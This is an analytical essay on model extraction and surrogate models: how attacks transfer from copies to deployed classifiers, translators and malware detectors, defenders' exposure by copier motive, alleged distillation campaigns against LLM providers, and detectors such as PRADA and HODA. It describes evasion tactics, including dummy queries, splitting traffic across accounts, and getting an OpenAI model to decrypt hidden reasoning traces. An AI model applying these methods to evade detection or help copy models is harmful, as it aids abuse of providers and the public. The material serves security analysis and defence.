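Published transfer rates don't all measure the same thing. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) takes the inputs that both models originally classified correctly and that fool the surrogate after alteration, and measures the share that also fool the target. Other researchers divide by all the altered inputs. If 60% of altered inputs fool the surrogate and 40% of those fool the target, the rate is 40% by the first method and 24% by the second. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) divides by the fake images the target caught before alteration, so fakes it would have missed anyway don't inflate the result.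 The first method suits the formula m·t best, since an attacker who rehearses can discard everything that fails on the surrogate.

### The early tests on commercial services

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues tested transfer to commercial services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They uploaded pictures of handwritten digits and had each service train a classifier on them. Then they acted as outsiders who could see only the label the classifier gave each picture.

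Researchers built two surrogates of the MetaMind classifier, starting one from 150 pictures in a public collection and the other from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. They generated variations of each set and submitted them to the classifier for labels, which took 6,400 queries for the trackpad set. They used the surrogates to alter 10,000 test digits in ways that left them readable to people. MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 84.24% of the digits altered with the first surrogate and 78.72% of those altered with the second.

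Using 800 queries per service, researchers built surrogates for Amazon's and Google's classifiers. Inputs designed to fool the surrogates also fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time. Both surrogates used logistic regression. According to Amazon's documentation, its classifier did too, and the researchers thought this simple kind of model was especially easy to fool.

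These rates somewhat overstate the attacker's success. They include digits that the target would have misread unaltered, about 8% of all digits for Amazon's classifier. Any wrong answer also counted as a success, whereas a spammer needs one particular wrong answer. The researchers had also supplied the targets' training data themselves. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in this test trained models on customers' own data, unlike Google's ready-made image recognition service.

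Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, attacked three finished products, the English-to-German translators of Google, Bing and Systran. They copied each translator by having it translate about 4.5 million sentences, and estimated that the data for such a copy could cost as little as $10. They then tried two kinds of attack. A "flip" changes a few words of a sentence so that one chosen word in the translation becomes its opposite. A "nonsense" attack garbles a sentence without changing its translation, so gibberish could produce a threat, for example.

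The table compares these results with the MetaMind ones. Scores are accuracy for digits and BLEU for translation. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Target | Target's score | Surrogate's score | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, from public digits | 95.0% | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| MetaMind, from trackpad digits | 95.0% | 67.0% | 78.7% |
| Google's translator | 32.0 | 31.5 | 22.0% (flips), 17.5% (nonsense) |
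| Bing's translator | 32.9 | 32.4 | 12.0% (flips), 14.5% (nonsense) |
| Systran's translator | 27.8 | 27.6 | 23.0% (flips), 11.0% (nonsense) |

### Recent measurements

Newer tests of deployed services mostly found success rates between these extremes. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested hate-speech detectors including Google's Perspective and OpenAI's omni-moderation model. Attacks prepared on a surrogate typically succeeded against the real detector 21% to 52% of the time. Attacks developed directly against the detector succeeded more often, so rehearsing offline kept an attacker's attempts private but lowered the success rate.

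*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies Magika, a model that Gmail uses to recognise the type of an attached file and choose a suitable malware scanner. A malicious file that fools Magika may go to the wrong scanner and escape detection. Google had published the model, so an attacker could test files on it offline without first having to copy it. With this access, changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika about 90% of the time while keeping the files usable.

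The researchers also tested what would happen if Google kept its own version private. They altered files to fool a substitute model with the same design and similar training data, but different random starting parameters. With ten changed bytes, 35% of those files also fooled the target, compared with about 90% when the researchers used the target itself. The success rate dropped this much even though the substitute was closer to the target than most outsiders could train.

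Attackers can also combine offline testing with live attempts. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports that, in experiments on malware detectors, 44.7% of the files prepared entirely on a surrogate also evaded the target. When the researchers instead used the surrogate to train a program that chooses how to alter files, and allowed it up to 20 live attempts per file, 87.4% evaded the target.

The second method's success rate is about twice as high, but it also sends the target many more files. Out of 1,000 files, 126 would fail after 20 attempts each, which makes 2,520 failed submissions. The other 874 need at least one submission each, for a total of at least 3,394. That is at most one success for every 3.9 submissions, compared with one for every 2.2 when the attacker prepares everything offline. Someone who must get one particular file through would prefer the live attempts, while a spammer who can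 keep sending new messages might do better by preparing them offline.

### How faithful the surrogate must be

Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) repeat Jagielski and colleagues' claim that a reconnaissance attacker needs high fidelity in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*. The early tests seem to contradict this. The worst surrogate in the table misread a third of all digits but had a transfer rate of nearly 79%, while near-perfect copies of the translators had transfer rates of 11% to 23%.

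Much of that contrast comes from the difficulty of the attacks. An attack on a digit succeeded if it produced any of the nine wrong answers, whereas a flip had to turn one chosen word into its opposite. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that lenient tests like the digit one can overestimate how well attacks transfer. The translation copies were also less faithful than their scores suggest. They translated almost as well as the target but often used different words, and their output overlapped with the target's by 65.6 to 69.0 BLEU.

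It is fairer to compare surrogates of the same target. Papernot and colleagues did this and found "no strong correlation" between a surrogate's accuracy and its transfer rate. They based this on a classifier of traffic signs, where a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as two with 71%, or better. But they also tried nine surrogate designs on a digit classifier, with accuracies from 69% to 83% and transfer rates from 43% to 76%. The correlation between the two in their figures is about 0.88, or 0.81 without the surrogate that had the same design as the target. Nine designs are a small sample, but the better surrogates clearly tended to transfer better. (The gap between designs narrowed when the researchers altered the digits more heavily.)

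Wallace and colleagues measured how much copying a model helps an attacker. They prepared attacks on a translation model trained on public data, without Google's output, and 8.8% of them worked on Google's translator, about half the rate for attacks prepared on their copy of it. In a separate test on their own models, 38% of attacks prepared on a copy transferred to the original, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on different halves of the same data. Imitating the target therefore doubled or tripled the success rate, but some attacks worked even when prepared on a model that did not imitate it.

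A more powerful type of surrogate isn't always better. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) compares surrogates for language models that look for attacks in network traffic. Inputs prepared on simple logistic regression fooled the targets 50.5% of the time on average, and those prepared on a more complex model 50.1%. It also doesn't seem to matter much whether the surrogate itself is hard to fool. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 image classifiers by how well they resist attack and finds that the ranking doesn't reliably predict how well attacks prepared on them transfer.

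An attacker can evade a service without a highly faithful copy of it, although a closer copy does raise the number of successes. How close the copy must be depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. If 8.8% of the inputs that fool the copy also fool the real service, a spammer who sends 1,000 such messages can expect 88 to get through, which may be enough. An attacker with a single file to deliver would have a more than 90% chance of failing.

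The attacker also has to judge the surrogate without knowing t. Nguyen and colleagues studied surrogates that an outsider trains only on artificial pictures. One surrogate's accuracy swung unpredictably during training, from 51% after 7.4 million queries to 74% after 8.8 million. Without real test pictures, an outsider couldn't tell when to stop training, and would discover a bad choice only when the rehearsed items failed on the live service.

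### What lowers the transfer rate

A surrogate transfers less well when its training data differ from the target's, but the loss can be small. For Papernot and colleagues, using the trackpad digits instead of digits from the public collection reduced transfer by less than six percentage points. Copying the wrong model is a bigger problem. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes protecting photographs by altering them so that image-editing services refuse to edit them. Alterations tuned on OpenAI's public moderation service didn't reliably work on the moderation inside commercial image editors, including OpenAI's own, because those editors use a different model. An attacker who copies a company's public filter may likewise be testing against a model that the company's other products don't use.

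Preprocessing, whatever a service does to an input before the model reads it, can also lower transfer. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. When Nasr and colleagues had the target read different parts of the file from the surrogate, transfer fell sharply. But they got the success rate back above 90% by training up to 4,096 surrogates, each with a different guess about which parts the target read. A secret scrambling of the bytes was much harder to overcome. An attacker with 512 surrogates had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Different preprocessing therefore mainly adds work for the attacker, and how much depends on the number of possibilities the attacker has to cover.

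Many filters also combine several checks, and a surrogate usually imitates only one. Proofpoint, for example, said that most customers used a second spam engine besides the one that researchers had copied. If r is the share of items fooling the target model that also get past everything else, the expected number of successes falls from m·t to m·t·r. If r is 25%, the spammer's 400 successes fall to 100. Nasr and colleagues got a malicious PDF delivered through Gmail, with the Gmail team's permission, but it also had to get past rules unrelated to Magika. That one delivery proves the attack is possible but is too little evidence to estimate r.

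Retraining the target makes an existing surrogate out of date. The fall from 90% to 35% for Magika gives a rough idea of the effect, since the two models differed only in the random elements of training and their samples of similar data. The effect can be far larger if the provider also trains the target on altered inputs. When Papernot and colleagues trained their own digit classifier this way, the share of altered digits made with a surrogate that fooled the classifier fell to 1.31%, although 93.55% still fooled the surrogate. With alterations stronger than those in the training data, the share that fooled the classifier rose to 10.30%.

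### Whether real attackers do this

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers use much simpler tactics than those in the research literature. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by the kind of input researchers craft with gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose AI system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers examined a few of the others, they found decades-old tricks.

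A 2021 contest suggests why attackers still use old tricks. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries just to build a surrogate of a simple digit classifier. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but an expert who can succeed in 320 queries has little reason to build a surrogate first.

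Some targets are also hard to copy. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a spammer on Facebook has to get past several layers of checks, the first of which are meant to stop bulk attempts. Because the verdict is delayed and depends on several layers, the spammer can't easily learn what any one model decided. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detectors, which outsiders normally can't query at all. It cites other researchers' view that the most practical attacks on these detectors are simple changes made without queries or knowledge of the model. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports about 600,000 queries to image moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google, using seven simple image transformations and no surrogate model. It argues that evasion often doesn't need anything more elaborate.

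Nasr and colleagues also accept that attacks using gradients are rare in practice because something else is usually easier. But they present Gmail as an exception. Changing a few bytes to send malware to the wrong scanner takes far less skill and labour than disguising it from a specialised scanner.

A surrogate is worth building when the extra successes it brings are worth more than it costs. Suppose it costs a spammer $9,000 and raises the share of messages that pass the filter from 2% to 40%, or 380 more per 1,000. If each success is worth one cent, the surrogate pays for itself after about 2.4 million messages. If an old trick already gets 30% through, the surrogate adds only 100 successes per 1,000, and the spammer needs to send nine million messages, probably more than is possible before the filter's owner retrains it. An intruder who values each delivered file at $1,000 would recover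 the cost with nine extra successes.

Rehearsal is also hard to observe, so the lack of documented cases is weaker evidence than it looks. The provider sees the queries used to build the surrogate, which may resemble ordinary use, and later the finished items, perhaps from a different account. A victim can report that a malicious file got through but usually can't tell how the attacker tested it. The phishing sample has a similar gap because it consists of pages the detector was uncertain about, and a well-rehearsed page would look safe to the detector and never reach the experts. But rehearsed pages that worked less well on the real detector than on the surrogate could still end up in the sample, so if many phishers were rehearsing, the researchers would probably have seen some sign of it.

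This reply explains why evidence might be missing but doesn't supply any, and it would apply to almost any secret practice. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove their own claim either. Ordinary spammers and phishers probably don't bother with surrogates, but there is very little evidence about the few attackers who need only a handful of successes and have money to spend on them.

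Attackers may use surrogates even if the paper title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is literally true. The spammer who screened 20,000 messages ran them through a copy of the filter and kept the ones that passed, without calculating a gradient.

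## What the defender stands to lose under each motive

A provider's exposure is what the provider and the people who rely on it can lose if someone copies its model. It includes how large the loss can be, who bears it, when it occurs and whether anyone can repair it. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, say that the risk of an attack depends on its impact on the business and its likelihood. Exposure is the impact, so it can be large even for a motive that hardly anyone acts on.

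Providers can easily overlook who bears the loss, because their own accounts show only lost revenue. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, propose a scheme for reporting AI security incidents that helps the reporter identify the affected parties. Under two of the four motives, the first people to suffer are not the provider:

| Motive | How large can the loss be? | Who bears it? | When does it occur? | Can anyone repair it? |
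|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding fees | One customer's bill | The provider | Month by month, once the customer stops paying | Partly, if a better or cheaper API wins the customer back |
| Building a rival | The revenue from every customer the rival might win | The provider, and possibly the public | Over months or years, once the rival launches | A rival can withdraw a copy it hosts, but nobody can recall released files |
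| Cloning a scoring rule | The usefulness of the score | Everyone who relies on the score, then the provider | Gradually, as people learn the rule and adapt | Yes, by changing the rule, until people learn the new one |
| Rehearsing evasion | The harm done by whatever gets through | Customers and the public, then the provider | Possibly within hours | Retraining can limit further harm but can't undo past harm |

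### One vendor, four kinds of copier

A hypothetical vendor moderates comments for 200 websites. Each website sends a million comments a month at $0.0011 each, so it pays $1,100 a month and the vendor takes in $220,000. Someone builds a surrogate from 50,000 queries, which cost $55. That is one query for every 4,000 the vendor handles in a month.

If the copier is one of the 200 websites and wants to stop paying, the vendor loses at most $1,100 a month, or 0.5% of its revenue. Its lost profit is smaller because it no longer has to process the website's comments. The loss also ends when the website would have left anyway, so if the website would have switched to an open model after a year, copying cost the vendor at most $13,200.

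If the copier sells a rival service and wins 20 of the websites, the vendor loses $22,000 a month. It may also have to lower its price to keep the other 180, and a 10% cut would cost another $19,800 a month. If the rival releases the copy's files, any of the 200 websites can run the copy itself, so the vendor could lose the whole $220,000 a month.

These figures overstate the loss if the rival would have appeared anyway. Shafran and colleagues object that a copier's costs are comparable to the original developer's, and a company that can afford those costs could perhaps have built a similar product without copying the target. In that case, the vendor's loss from copying is limited to the period by which copying brought the rival's launch forward. If the surrogate brought it forward by six months, the vendor loses $22,000 a month for six months, or $132,000.

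The vendor's development spending is also a poor measure of its loss, because the vendor still has the model and loses some of the income that was supposed to pay for it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. The leading American developers spend billions on training and try to recover the money through subscriptions and API fees, which works only as long as customers can't get the same abilities elsewhere.

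A scoring rule can lose its value even if no customer leaves. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 comments are abusive, and the vendor's model removes 90 of them and nothing else. Of the 910 comments that appear, ten are abusive, or 1.1%. The copier then publishes what they learned about the rule from the surrogate, and half of the people whose abuse the model used to catch learn to reword it. The model now removes only 45 comments, so 55 of the 955 that appear are abusive, or 5.8%. An approved comment is now about five times as likely to be abusive, and one person's copy could cause this on all 200 websites.

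People already share ways to evade moderation models without building surrogates. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. One had seen users test comments to find out what triggered the organisation's abuse and spam models, then tell others how to get past them.

The defender doesn't always lose when people adapt to its model. A commenter who removes a slur to get past the model has done what the website wanted. A borrower who learns that paying off debts raises a credit score, and pays them off, may have become a safer customer. The score becomes unreliable when people can change the model's inputs without changing what the website or bank cares about.

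Finally, suppose the copier is a scammer who tests comments on the surrogate and raises the share that get through from 2% to 40%, as in the earlier spam example. At 1,000 comments a day, 380 more scams get through daily, or 11,400 over 30 days. If each does two dollars of harm on average, the total is $22,800, slightly more than the rival costs the vendor in a month. Almost none of this harm appears in the vendor's accounts, and the vendor earns $12.54 for checking the 11,400 comments it should have removed. It starts to lose money only when websites complain or cancel.

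### What the $55 doesn't reveal

The copier pays $55 for queries in all four cases, so the vendor can't judge the size of its loss from their price. Charging ten times as much wouldn't change any of the losses above unless it deterred the copier. A vendor that investigates suspected copiers in order of bill size would give the fee avoider and the scammer the same priority.

The harm from a slow response also depends on the motive. If the vendor takes three months to respond after a copier starts using the surrogate, it loses $3,300 to the fee avoider or $66,000 to the rival, with the losses building steadily. The scammer could send a month's 30,000 comments in one afternoon, so all 11,400 extra scams, and any malicious links in them, would reach readers before the vendor could retrain its model.

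Retraining helps against a scammer who keeps sending scams. If it reduces the share that gets through from 40% to 10%, the extra scams fall from 380 to 80 per 1,000. A copy whose files are already public keeps working after the vendor retrains, although it may slowly lose customers if the vendor's model improves and nobody updates the copy.

A copier's purpose can also change after the queries have stopped. A website owner who built a surrogate to save $1,100 a month might later sell it, publish it or lose it to a thief. The vendor would then lose much more from the same 50,000 answers.

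### Do copies lack the original's safeguards?

Providers of large language models argue that copying also harms the public. OpenAI gives the example of an adversary who distils a model's cyber skills and uses the copy in attacks the original would have refused to assist. Anthropic said in February that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and that releasing such models would spread dangerous abilities beyond any government's control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, went further the same month, claiming in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but have learned "little, if any" of the original's safety training.

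A copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as the classifiers that screen requests and answers, run separately from the model on the provider's servers, so nobody can copy them by training on the model's answers. Others are refusals that the model learned in training. A copy can learn these only from examples, and a competitor that asks for code and mathematics will see few refusals and has little reason to keep them. OpenAI points out that even a copy trained on harmless answers about coding and defensive security may still learn skills that are useful for attacks.

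A copied model that lacks the original's safeguards can still have its own. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to help steer its models away from sensitive political subjects, which suggests that a copier can add restrictions when it wants them. The decision to copy a model is separate from the decision whether to train the copy to refuse help with cyberattacks.

Neither Anthropic's February statement nor the Frontier Model Forum's brief offers any measurements. Just Security refers to research suggesting that distillation can weaken safety training. It says in one place that safeguards "do not necessarily transfer" to released copies, but elsewhere makes the much stronger claim that extracted abilities are "stripped of their safety constraints". OpenAI's study of reasoning traces measured how much cyber skill a student model gained, which bears on whether dangerous abilities transfer,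 but it didn't test whether the student would refuse harmful requests.

A direct test would send the same harmful requests to the teacher and to the student before and after distillation, then count the refusals. If the student refused less often after distillation, distillation would have weakened its safeguards. If it rarely refused even before distillation, the harm would come from adding abilities to a poorly protected model.

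Just Security also cites the Jamestown Foundation, which documented dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. The contracts are good evidence that the Chinese military wants these models. They don't show how much of the models' ability came from American models, or that American safeguards would have prevented these uses.

The companies that warn about lost safeguards also stand to lose revenue to the copies. Anthropic made its safety argument in the same statement as its case for chip restrictions. In Interconnects, Lambert accepts that some Chinese companies abuse American APIs, but he would call this "jailbreaking or abuse" rather than distillation. He worries about regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the established companies. He expects that Western academics and smaller companies would suffer most if new rules drove Chinese open models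 out of the United States.

Lambert adds that the providers' terms generally forbid customers from using outputs to build competing language models, but that the providers have seldom enforced this. Rare enforcement is only weak evidence that lost safeguards are not their main concern, because earlier models had fewer dangerous abilities to pass on.

Another objection is that the providers did much the same to others. *Distilling the arguments down* compares their complaint to one made by authors and publishers, whose work AI companies used without permission to build competing products. The objection is fair when a provider wants sympathy for lost revenue, but it has no bearing on whether a copied model would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

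The provider's commercial loss and the harm to the public don't depend on each other. A copy would take just as many customers from the provider even if it had excellent safeguards. An equally capable open model with no safeguards would be just as dangerous if its developer had copied nobody. Copying harms the public only to the extent that it makes a dangerous ability available sooner, or with weaker safeguards, than it otherwise would be. A released copy of a leading model quite likely does this, but nobody has shown how large the effect is. Public harm is hardly a concern for the moderation vendor, whose model can only judge comments.

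### What organisations say they fear

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations and asked which attack would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Six chose model stealing, and two chose adversarial examples, the altered inputs used for evasion. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack.) A large retailer said it would be "worrisome" if someone could reverse-engineer its proprietary algorithm. The researchers suggest that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages.

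Most of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields, and the researchers had shown them a list of attacks. Grosse and colleagues first asked their 139 participants to name their most pressing security challenges without showing them a list. Only one named model stealing, although seven mentioned protecting intellectual property.

Participants had more to say once the researchers described model stealing to them. Eight replies cited the loss of intellectual property, five the profit a competitor could make, and four the financial loss. One participant said the attack would let competitors "achieve our better results with minimum efforts". But 13 replies dismissed it as irrelevant to how the organisation used its model. The concerns participants raised fit copying by a rival much better than copying to avoid fees.

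In the same survey, about 17% of participants said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Only five of their descriptions clearly concerned attacks on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Two of the evasion cases were errors by self-driving vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that organisations' concern is low to medium because few of them give outsiders much access to their models. That may justify their low concern, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a company that sells access through an API.

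They may also know too little about the attacks to worry. Grosse and colleagues found that participants with prior knowledge of attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern was correlated with a background in cybersecurity but not in machine learning. But they surveyed only 12 professionals and recruited some through a cybersecurity conference in 2023.

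More recent surveys emphasise data. Exposure of sensitive data tops the list of concerns about AI use in Darktrace's *Chapter 1*, with 61%, while risks to a model's integrity, such as poisoning, get 34%. Model copying is not among the eight concerns listed. Darktrace sells security products, but it surveyed over 1,500 security leaders, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with staff who monitor organisations for cyberattacks. They worried about leaks of customer data, poisoning and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. All but one distrusted the companies that provide the language models.

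These respondents mainly use AI models and don't sell access to them, so they would not bear the losses from fee avoidance or a rival product. The moderation vendor's 200 customers would probably give similar answers, since a rival built on the vendor's model would cost them nothing and might lower their bills. The customers do have reason to fear the scammer's copy, but they would notice only the scams and could not know that the scammer had practised on a surrogate.

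## Inferring the motive from query traffic

A provider's logs show what each account asked, when it asked and what the model replied. They don't show what the customer did with the replies, so a provider that suspects copying has to infer the purpose from the queries. Each motive should leave its own pattern, but most of these patterns are guesses about what a sensible copier would do:

| Motive | Expected traffic | Inferred or observed? |
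|---|---|---|
| Avoiding fees | The customer's ordinary workload, then a sharp fall once the surrogate takes over | Inferred |
| Building a rival | Broad, difficult tasks in large numbers | Observed, according to the providers |
| Cloning a scoring rule | Many near-identical items on either side of a threshold | Mostly inferred |
| Rehearsing evasion | A burst of queries while the surrogate is in training, then silence | Inferred |

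A customer copying the service to avoid fees should be the hardest to notice. For one of the moderation vendor's 200 websites, 50,000 queries are 5% of a month's traffic. If the website trains on answers it has already stored, the vendor sees only a later fall in volume, which would look the same if the website had switched providers.

The query pattern of companies building rivals is the best documented, because providers reported such campaigns in 2026. Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, sometimes with confirmation from other providers, to attribute the campaigns it described in February to particular companies. According to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*, Anthropic also compared the timing of one campaign with the competitor's published product plans, and matched metadata from another to the public profiles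 of senior staff. Almost anyone could send a long list of hard coding questions, so Anthropic's case that the purpose was to build a rival depends heavily on who sent them.

Someone cloning a loan-scoring rule might submit the same application with an income of $40,000, which the service refuses, and $60,000, which it accepts. Testing the midpoint and halving the gap ten times locates the threshold to within about $20. Repeating this for 20 facts about the applicant takes some 200 applications, nearly all of them almost identical. Grosse and colleagues' survey reports users testing comments on a filter, which is the closest thing to an observation of this pattern. A copier can avoid the pattern if the service returns scores, because the scores of ordinary items reveal much of the rule.

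The weakest clue to motive is that an account has stopped querying. An attacker who has finished a surrogate has no reason to continue, but customers also stop when their projects end. NSA, CISA and FBI also describe campaigns that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, so the inactive account may belong to a rival who is still copying the service elsewhere. Even when the attacker has stopped because the surrogate is finished, the provider notices too late to prevent the copying.

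### PRADA: distances between queries

Researchers have mostly tried to detect extraction itself, whatever its purpose. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, examines how far apart an account's queries are. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, summarise the method. If each picture is a list of n pixel values, the distance between pictures x and y is

‖x − y‖ = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

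For each new query xᵢ, PRADA calculates the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same account:

dᵢ = the smallest ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ for any j < i

PRADA assumes that these distances form a bell curve for an ordinary customer but not for a copier. Someone who starts with 100 pictures and generates thousands of slight variations, as Papernot and colleagues did against MetaMind, produces many small, similar distances. PRADA flags an account when its distances depart too far from the bell curve.

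A copier escapes detection if its query distances form a bell curve. It can make them look normal by adding dummy queries, though these use up some of the query budget and contribute nothing to the surrogate. According to Yao and colleagues' comparison of detectors, PRADA has some ability to cope with dummy queries but doesn't protect against copiers who send existing photographs or wholly artificial pictures.

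That is a serious gap for a provider worried about theft. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) copied a classifier of small photographs in several ways, using 50,000 queries each time. Surrogates trained on slightly altered pictures agreed with the target on 41% to 44% of test pictures, while those trained on existing photographs from other public collections agreed on 80% to 81%. PRADA is designed to catch the first kind of copying, which produced much worse copies, although a poor copy may still be good enough for evasion.

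### HODA: easy and hard queries

HODA, a detector by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, measures how hard each query is for the target model to classify. The provider saves several versions of its model during training, perhaps after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 passes through the training data, and numbers them from 0 to 4. It then runs each incoming picture through all of them. The picture's hardness is the number of the earliest version that gives it the same label as every later version.

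If all five versions label a picture "cat", its hardness is 0. If they answer "dog, cat, dog, cat, cat", its hardness is 3. The provider doesn't need to know whether the picture shows a cat.

Ordinary queries to the ten-category classifier in these tests included many easy pictures, but copiers' queries included very few because they resembled the training data less. HODA compares the distribution of hardness in an account's queries with that in ordinary queries, and flags the account if the difference exceeds a set limit. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues report that it detected copying with a high success rate after 100 queries, or 0.2% of the copier's 50,000, and outperformed PRADA by a large margin. HODA caught both copiers who altered pictures and those who used existing photographs.

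These results come from the team that devised the method, and they depend on two assumptions. One is that the copier has little or no in-distribution data. A customer copying a model to avoid fees has plenty of such data, so its queries should have the same mix of easy and hard items as other customers' queries.

The other assumption is that honest customers send pictures like those in the training data. When the researchers graded the ten-category pictures with a model trained on a different set of 100 categories, very few counted as easy. An honest customer whose pictures differ from the training data could therefore look like a copier.

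Both methods also need adapting for chatbots, the targets of the largest alleged campaigns. HODA depends on a label settling, but a chatbot's reply has no fixed label, and PRADA needs a sensible measure of distance between prompts.

Yao and colleagues describe another method, published in 2018, that might in principle catch a fee avoider. The provider uses a stand-in model to estimate how much a customer could have learned from its queries so far. But a customer who sends many queries can learn a lot without meaning to copy anything, and Yao and colleagues warn that the method may produce many false alarms.

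### Dividing the work among accounts

PRADA and HODA judge each account separately, so a copier can defeat them by using many accounts. A copier who splits 50,000 queries among 1,000 accounts sends 50 from each, half the number that HODA needed. PRADA would also miss two near-identical pictures sent from different accounts, because it never compares them.

Yao and colleagues try to solve this by comparing accounts. Their detector measures how much the target's internal response to each query differs from its response to typical training pictures. Queries made by the same method tend to produce similar differences, which can link accounts that one copier controls. The researchers report identifying such accounts with more than 91% accuracy. But two hospitals with the same unusual scanner might also produce similar differences, and a copier can blur the pattern. Just Security describes a network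 of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation queries with unrelated requests.

Providers can also look for signs that don't depend on the content of the queries. Anthropic linked accounts it attributed to DeepSeek through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The September advisory recommends monitoring several such signs, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists more of them. The explanations in the table are inferences:

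| Sign | Why a copying campaign might show it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | A program sends the queries | So does a customer-service tool |
| A new subscription that quickly reaches its maximum use | The account replaces one the provider banned | A company has moved an existing workload |
| An unusual balance between subscription and API use | The copier is using whichever route is cheaper | A developer is testing a new product |
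| One subscription with the traffic of a large company | A whole team shares it | One person runs large automated jobs |
| Coordinated behaviour across accounts | One system divides the work | Staff at one firm use the same software |
| Sudden changes in identifying metadata | The copier has switched to another proxy | The customer has changed networks |

These signs fit a rival's campaign, but they would probably not reveal a website that copies its provider's service by querying it from one legitimate account at its usual rate. The agencies also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to combine their records, since each may see only a small part of a campaign that uses all three.

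### OpenAI's account of July 2026

A provider can sometimes recognise a campaign by its requests even when each account sends very few. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to obtain reasoning traces that the company hides from users. Tom's Hardware explains that the customer's software receives the hidden trace as an encrypted block and sends it back with each request, so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. Some operators copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out.

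OpenAI dated the first activity, at low volume, to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it counted 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. Each user sent an average of about four requests over the two days, too few for the volume to look unusual or for HODA to assess. But ordinary customers rarely have reason to ask a model to decrypt hidden reasoning.

OpenAI said that by 28 July it had linked more than 15,000 users to the activity and fully disrupted it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that the number of suspicious users "had climbed" to 15,000. But The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* says that further investigation uncovered a group of that size. If The Tribune's version is right, many of those users may have been active for weeks, and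 the campaign may not have grown much in its last days.

The company called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation" and said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor. It attributed only a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson describes them as working on Moonshot's behalf, which is a stronger claim, because someone associated with a company can act without its instructions.

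OpenAI didn't say how many of the users it had linked to Moonshot, so the core cluster could be a few hundred accounts or most of the total. Johnson points out that OpenAI also gave no technical evidence for the attribution, and the company told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons". OpenAI may have good evidence, but outsiders can't assess it.

The requests are better evidence of the operators' motive than of their success. OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. Even if every request on those two days had produced a trace, 16,000 would be only 2% of the number of worked solutions DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. Still, hidden reasoning is much more useful for training a rival model than for sorting messages or getting spam past a filter, so the motive is easier to infer here than from ordinary coding questions.

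### Bought transcripts

A company can train on a model's answers without querying the model itself. The Chinese AI company SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from third parties. If a buyer never contacts the provider, the logs contain only the sellers' traffic, so there are no queries from the buyer for PRADA or HODA to analyze.

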